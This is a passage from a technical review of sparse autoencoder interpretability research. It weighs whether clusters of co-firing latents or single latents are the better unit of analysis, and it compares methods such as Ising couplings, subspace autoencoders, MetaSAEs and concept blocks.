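Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with four other measures of similarity, including the cosine similarity of decoder directions. For each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), they took the three latents that best accounted for it. They then checked whether each measure was high between latents for the same concept and low between latents for different concepts. The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder similarity and the ordinary correlation of strengths did not recover the three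 groups.

This test is small, with nine latents and only nine same-concept pairs. It supports grouping latents by when they fire, but it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra work, since the simpler measure did about as well. The test also doesn't contradict the successful search for weekday and month clusters by decoder similarity in GPT-2 Small and Mistral, because three latents that span a space may well be nearly perpendicular.

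*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder similarity and co-firing don't constrain each other, even when reconstruction is perfect. For example, a dictionary might have two latents with the same direction, one that fires on legal texts and one that fires on all other texts. Their cosine similarity is 1, but they never fire together. Conversely, two latents with perpendicular directions might always fire together in the same proportion, because the properties they represent always occur together.

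On the artificial data, the couplings grouped latents by shape most cleanly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. The reconstruction score peaked at about four, so the best setting for reconstructing a shape from a few latents isn't necessarily the best for finding the group. In a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama with 64 active latents, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without the researchers specifying what to look for. It also found a group they had not known about, which seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

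### Viewing a group through its span

Bhalla and colleagues plotted days and colours in three ways using the top three latents, and compared these plots with one of the original activations. The first used the latents' strengths as coordinates, and the second used the vectors that the latents contribute to the reconstruction. The third projected the original activations onto the latents' span, keeping only the part of each activation that lies in that space. The projection showed the shapes most faithfully.

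The projection doesn't use the encoder, so it retains points outside the cone and parts of the span that the encoder assigns to other latents. A cluster's span may therefore be more useful than the strengths of its latents for studying the language model's representation. But the projection's success isn't evidence that the blends carry the same information. These prompts also vary mainly in the concept being tested, so a projection onto three unrelated directions could show a distorted version of the same shape. Comparing the cluster with random latents would show how much its directions contribute.

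Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether different dictionaries agree. They used optimal transport to match the latents of one dictionary with those of another with the smallest total mismatch. Decoder directions matched poorly, and activation strengths on random text matched only slightly better. The dictionaries agreed closely when activation strengths were compared only on the points of a particular concept. The researchers conclude that dictionaries share the geometry that groups of latents encode, even if the individual latents differ.

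This agreement between dictionaries is a good reason to trust groups more than single latents, although agreement is also easier when the comparison covers only one concept. Any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve the differences between days such as Monday and Tuesday, and a set of weekday prompts contains few other differences. Comparing groups of unrelated latents on the same prompts would be a useful control.

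Bhalla and colleagues warn that recovering groups after training is possible but unreliable. Some latents respond to several concepts, which confuses co-firing patterns, and the quality of the groups is limited by how the dictionary has divided the concept. Goodfire doesn't consider regrouping the most efficient approach either. It has developed autoencoders that switch whole blocks of directions on or off and allow directions within a block to have negative strengths. On a mixture of artificial shapes, Fel and colleagues found that these blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance on average, compared with about 53 percent for a standard TopK autoencoder.

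Allowing negative strengths probably accounts for part of this improvement. Fel and colleagues modified another method with multi-dimensional units to allow negative strengths and select whole blocks, and its score rose from 71 to 85 percent. But they made both changes together, so the effect of each is unknown, and their tests on real networks used only image models.

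## The cluster or the single latent as the unit of analysis

Interpreting a cluster takes more work than labelling its latents one at a time, because someone has to choose the group, plot it and explain what different combinations of activations mean. The extra work is worthwhile only if the latents' relative activation strengths carry information about the text that their separate labels miss. The language model must also use that information, and the group must not be an accident of one dictionary or of picking the best-looking plots. Each of these claims needs its own test, because evidence for one isn't evidence for another.

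### What the strengths predict

To test whether the latents' activation strengths carry information, one can use different parts of the cluster's activity to predict, on new tokens, a property with known values, such as the proportion in "a third of" or "half of".

| What the prediction uses | What a gain over the rows above would show |
|---|---|
| The strength of the best single latent | (starting point) |
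| Which latents are on | The combination matters |
| All the strengths, in a weighted sum | How strongly the latents fire matters |
| All the strengths and their ratios | The meaning of one strength depends on another |
| The whole activation vector | The model holds information that the cluster lacks |

The weighted sum is the most important baseline. Suppose two latents have strengths of (3, 1) or (12, 4) on "many of", and (1, 3) or (4, 12) on "almost all of". No cut-off on either latent alone separates the phrases, but subtracting the first strength from the second does, giving −2 and −8 for "many of" and 2 and 8 for "almost all of". A weighted sum can thus show which side of a given ratio a token falls on, but not the ratio itself. The first latent makes up three quarters of the total at both (3, 1) and (12, 4), while the difference is four times as large at (12, 4). Ratios should improve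 a prediction mainly when the property is graded and the overall intensity varies.

In Levinson's barycentric test, a cluster only has to beat the best single latent. This is easier than beating the combined evidence from latents interpreted separately, so passing the test doesn't rule out that separate interpretations are enough.

A cluster should also beat random groups of the same size, but groups drawn from the whole dictionary are too easy to beat because their latents rarely fire together. With 80 of 16,384 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on about 0.5 percent of tokens, so two independent latents that fire at this rate are both active on only about 24 tokens in a million. A fairer control is a random group of latents that are active on the same tokens as the cluster. If a random handful of the latents active on "of" predicts the quantity equally well, the cluster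 is not special.

### What separate labels miss

The second claim is about labels, so the test needs readers, either people or language models. Two groups of readers see how strongly each latent in the cluster fires on new tokens and try to predict the text. One group also has a label for each latent, and the other has a description of what the combinations mean. The separate labels miss something only if the group with the description predicts the text better.

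Clarke and colleagues' own findings provide much of the case for using the single latent as the unit of analysis. They conclude that most latents are independent and that most latents in clusters are still interpretable alone. For example, the two latents for "how" in the sense of manner fire only on that use. Even the weekday hub, their best example of a latent that needs its cluster, can have its own label once someone notices the missing space.

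A better label might also account for how strongly a latent activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a way to test this. A language model writes an explanation of one latent from passages that activate it. A judge then receives three new passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and ranks them by strength using only the explanation. For the "all of" latent, the label "a large share of a group, strongest for the whole group" gives the judge a basis for ranking "most of" above "many of", which the label "all of" does not. If the judge ranks passages correctly using the longer label, that label already covers much of what the blend seemed to add.

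### Use by the model, and chance

To test whether the model uses the latents' relative strengths, one can rotate the cluster's contribution within its span while keeping its length fixed, which changes the proportions but not the overall strength. If the model uses them, the output should change more than it does when the contribution is rotated by the same angle towards a random direction. The change should also differ from the sum of the effects of changing each latent alone. If it equals that sum, the test gives no reason to treat the latents as a unit.

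To rule out selection, researchers must choose clusters at random and mix in random groups of latents, without the interpreter knowing which are which. If one random group in twenty looks meaningful, a search through 200 would turn up about ten by chance. A cluster should also reappear in other dictionaries for the same layer. The "of" cluster partly passes this test because a sparser dictionary has a similar one. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries agree on the geometry of some concepts even when their latents differ.

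### Clusters in wider dictionaries

Co-firing may also become less of a problem as dictionaries grow. Clarke and colleagues compared seven dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, from 768 to 49,152 latents. In the larger dictionaries, latents fired together less often, and fewer pairs did so more often than chance predicts. The clusters became smaller and fewer, and the share of latents in clusters fell before levelling off. The researchers take this as a reassuring sign that single latents are interpretable.

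Part of the decline comes from the growing number of possible pairs. If 30 latents are active on every token, they form 435 pairs, out of about 295,000 possible pairs in the narrowest dictionary and 1.2 billion in the widest. The average pair therefore fires together about 4,100 times less often in the widest dictionary, whether or not the latents are independent. The drop in the number of pairs that fire together more often than chance is better evidence.

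The clusters are also hard to compare across dictionary widths. The limit of 200 latents in the largest group is 26 percent of the narrowest dictionary but 0.4 percent of the widest, so it is much stricter for wide dictionaries. Once the share of clustered latents levels off, doubling the width doubles the number of clustered latents, so if the clusters are also shrinking, there must be more of them. The claim that clusters become fewer probably holds for their share of the dictionary, but not for their number at every width.

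Clarke and colleagues suggest that composition may become less common in wider autoencoders, as single latents for combinations such as "red circle" replace separate latents for "red" and "circle", but that ambiguity may persist. They didn't test this, but one could do so by sorting the clusters by kind at each of the seven widths.

Even if composition fades, the widest dictionary isn't necessarily the best choice. It takes more compute to train, and the team points out that a compositional code may be easier to interpret than a long list of combinations. That would be a reason to keep a small dictionary and interpret its clusters.

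### Four answers from 2026

Other researchers change the dictionary itself, or the standard for judging it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces SASA, in which each unit is a small subspace. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) keeps single latents but trains them to be harder to build from shared parts. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) choose a list of concepts in advance and give each one its own block of numbers. Zhang and Wang set out criteria for a good dictionary and measure how far existing designs fall short.

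| Approach | Proper unit | Cost in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SASA | A subspace of several dimensions | Recovers 98.7% of the model's next-token performance, against 99.6–99.7% for standard designs |
| MetaSAEs | A latent that resists decomposition | Error 9.3% higher; next-token loss 3.1% above the original model's, against 2.5% without the change |
| Concept blocks | A named concept with ten numbers | No figure reported |
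| Atomic units | One latent per concept | None, since it is an evaluation |

The percentages for SASA are on a scale where 0 percent is the performance when zeros replace the model's activations and 100 percent is the performance with the original activations. SASA leaves three to four times as much of the performance unrecovered, even though the percentages look close together.

### Subspaces as units

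SASA's main comparison, on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, uses 4,096 groups of six directions each. For each token, SASA keeps the 20 groups with the largest combined strength and sets the rest to zero. The strengths inside an active group can be negative, so the group can represent any vector in the span of its directions, not just those in a cone. Training puts no sparsity penalty on the strengths inside a group, which removes the incentive to add redundant directions.

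*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether the unit that detects a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also identifies the specific member, such as Tuesday. Across ten families, a linear classifier averaged 86.2 percent accuracy using one group of six numbers and 68.9 percent using up to six ordinary latents from the best standard design. With up to 24 directions, accuracy rose to 94.8 and 86.7 percent, respectively.

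This is a linear read-out with an equal budget, but the selection rule favours groups. A unit was eligible only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday is active on roughly a seventh of weekday examples, so the classifier couldn't use it, although seven such latents would identify the day almost perfectly. The result is good evidence that SASA's family-wide units carry more information than ordinary family-wide latents, but it doesn't compare those units with the best set of single latents.

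SASA also had less feature absorption on the same families, at 23.9 percent against 46.4 percent for the best standard design. But that comparison holds the number of active directions fixed, and SASA then reconstructs less accurately. The paper's results for dictionaries with 12,288 directions allow a comparison at similar accuracy. For each accuracy level, the table pairs SASA with the standard design that had the lowest absorption.

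| Design | Active units | Performance recovered | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 20 groups | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| Matryoshka | 30 latents | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| SASA | 40 groups | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK | 60 latents | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |

At the lower accuracy, subspace units have almost no advantage in absorption but a large one in identifying members. At the higher accuracy, both advantages are small, and the difference in absorption is within the variation between training runs. The benefit of subspace units therefore depends heavily on how sparse the dictionary is.

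The steering experiments on Mistral 7B have better controls. Each prompt named a month or weekday and then led up to a second mention, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". For months, removing one group's subspace at the first mention lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing another month group, the weekday group or a random subspace left it at 84.7 percent or more. Weekdays gave similar results. The total probability doesn't show which month the model named, so the experiments didn't test whether the position inside the group matters. They also didn't compare the group with an ordinary latent or a co-firing cluster.

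One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so a group can be too broad a unit, just as a single latent can be too narrow. Automatic explanations predicted the activity of groups with 83.2 percent accuracy, slightly below the 86.3 to 88.4 percent for ordinary latents. Those explanations cover only when a group is active and how strongly, so researchers still have to find meaningful coordinates inside it by hand.

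### Latents that resist decomposition

Levinson starts from the opposite complaint, that one latent often merges several things. In earlier work, researchers had broken down a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". To discourage such mergers, Levinson trains a second autoencoder with 1,800 latents to rebuild the 20,480 decoder directions of the first. The first autoencoder incurs a penalty for each direction d:

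p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

where d̂ is the second autoencoder's version of d, and σ sets how quickly the penalty fades as the two diverge. A direction that is easy to rebuild has a penalty near one.

Levinson measured co-firing by the correlation between two latents' on-off records, which is zero if the latents fire independently. At layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, the average size of this correlation was about 0.00210 in the dictionary trained with the penalty, 7.5 percent lower than the 0.00227 in a dictionary trained without it. But four other dictionaries trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, so the reduction relative to them is only about 2 percent, assuming the measurements were otherwise the same. An average over 209 million pairs also can't show whether any small, tightly linked clusters broke up.

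Interpretability also improved only slightly. The average score for automatic explanations, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and 51.6 percent of matched latents improved. A stronger penalty backfired, raising co-firing by 2.6 to 3.8 percent and reconstruction error by 13 to 20 percent. Results for Gemma 2 9B point the same way, but Levinson calls them only directional because training had not fully converged.

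The individual examples are more relevant to clusters. Without the penalty, one latent fired on both "too hot" and "me too". With it, each sense had its own latent. The original latent's activity had correlations of 0.71 and 0.80 with the two new ones. If a and b are two latents' correlations with a third, the correlation between the two is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which is 0.14 here. The new latents must therefore fire together more often than chance predicts. For "cookies" in Gemma 2 9B, the same calculation gives a correlation of at least 0.32 between a latent for food and one for browser cookies.

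Splitting a word's senses thus seems to have produced co-firing pairs like the ones Clarke and colleagues found on ambiguous words. This fits their suggestion that ambiguity may remain in finer dictionaries, although the pairs might co-fire on unambiguous uses as well. The new latents for "too" were also harder to explain, scoring 0.68 and 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the original.

### Blocks for named concepts

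El Harzli and colleagues choose their units in advance rather than discovering them. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using attributes such as hair colour, pose and objects held. Each attribute has a block of ten numbers, which are zero unless the prompt contains that attribute. A linear decoder learns to rebuild the prompt's embedding from these blocks. The team could change a character's hair colour by swapping one block for another, in combinations of attributes that were absent from training. They inspected more than 50 images and found the right colour every time, though some edits also altered other parts of the picture.

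In the tested version, each concept has the same ten numbers in every prompt, so the decoder always converts them into the same vector. Each concept therefore has one direction rather than a multidimensional subspace, and it is either present or absent, like a single latent with a fixed strength. This version can't represent a blend or a degree. An encoder would let the numbers vary, but none was trained.

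The results are evidence that concepts can combine by addition, but they aren't evidence that a concept needs several dimensions. The method can't find concepts missing from the list, and El Harzli and colleagues haven't tried it on a language model's hidden states.

### One latent per concept

Zhang and Wang argue that an ideal dictionary would match latents and concepts one to one. It would cover every concept, leave no latent unused and activate only a few latents on each input. By this standard, a cluster may mean that the dictionary has spread one concept over several latents. But that judgment depends on the list of concepts. Using two latents for "most of" is a failure if "most of" is on the list, but correct if the list has only "some" and "all".

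The ranking test covered more than 600 dictionaries, and guessing would be right one time in six. For the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activity, the judge ranked all three passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference is small, but it affects the latents that any explanation relies on most. These latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning other latents with very similar decoder directions.

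One such pair comes from a dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only 7 times together, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.019. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added either direction where neither latent was active, the model's output changed in nearly the same way.

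A search for co-firing would miss this pair, and labeling each latent separately would make the two look unrelated. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5 percent fired in largely separate places. For such pairs, grouping by direction works better than analyzing single latents or co-firing clusters.

### A procedure for one cluster

These tests can be combined into a procedure for deciding how to report a cluster:

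1. Choose the cluster before looking at its plot, and set some text aside for testing. Search for other latents with similar decoder directions, since they may cover the same concept without firing alongside the cluster.
2. Label each latent using passages from its whole range of strengths, both with and without its partners active.
3. Write a description of what the combinations mean. On the reserved text, compare it with the separate labels, and compare the cluster's strengths with those of other latents active on the same tokens.
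4. Change the proportions inside the model while keeping the length of the contribution fixed, and compare the effect with those of the single latents and of random directions.
5. Repeat the third step with a dictionary of a different width or L0.

It makes sense to label the latents separately if each label stays accurate regardless of which other latents are active, and if the labels together predict the blends as well as the cluster's description does. Both conditions are likely to hold for attributes such as a weekday and a missing space.

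The span is worth describing as a unit if its description predicts new blends better than the labels do, and if the intervention and the second dictionary both support it. The description should cover what changes with direction, what changes with length, and which part of the cone real tokens occupy. If the predictions succeed but the intervention has no specific effect, the evidence supports a pattern in the dictionary but doesn't show that the model uses it.

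Neither the cluster nor the single latent is a good unit to report if the cluster predicts the property no better than other latents on the same tokens, or if the latents' labels fail when the latents firing with them change and no description of the combination does better. If the whole activation vector still predicts the property well, the model holds the information but the dictionary has divided it unhelpfully, and it makes more sense to study the activations directly.
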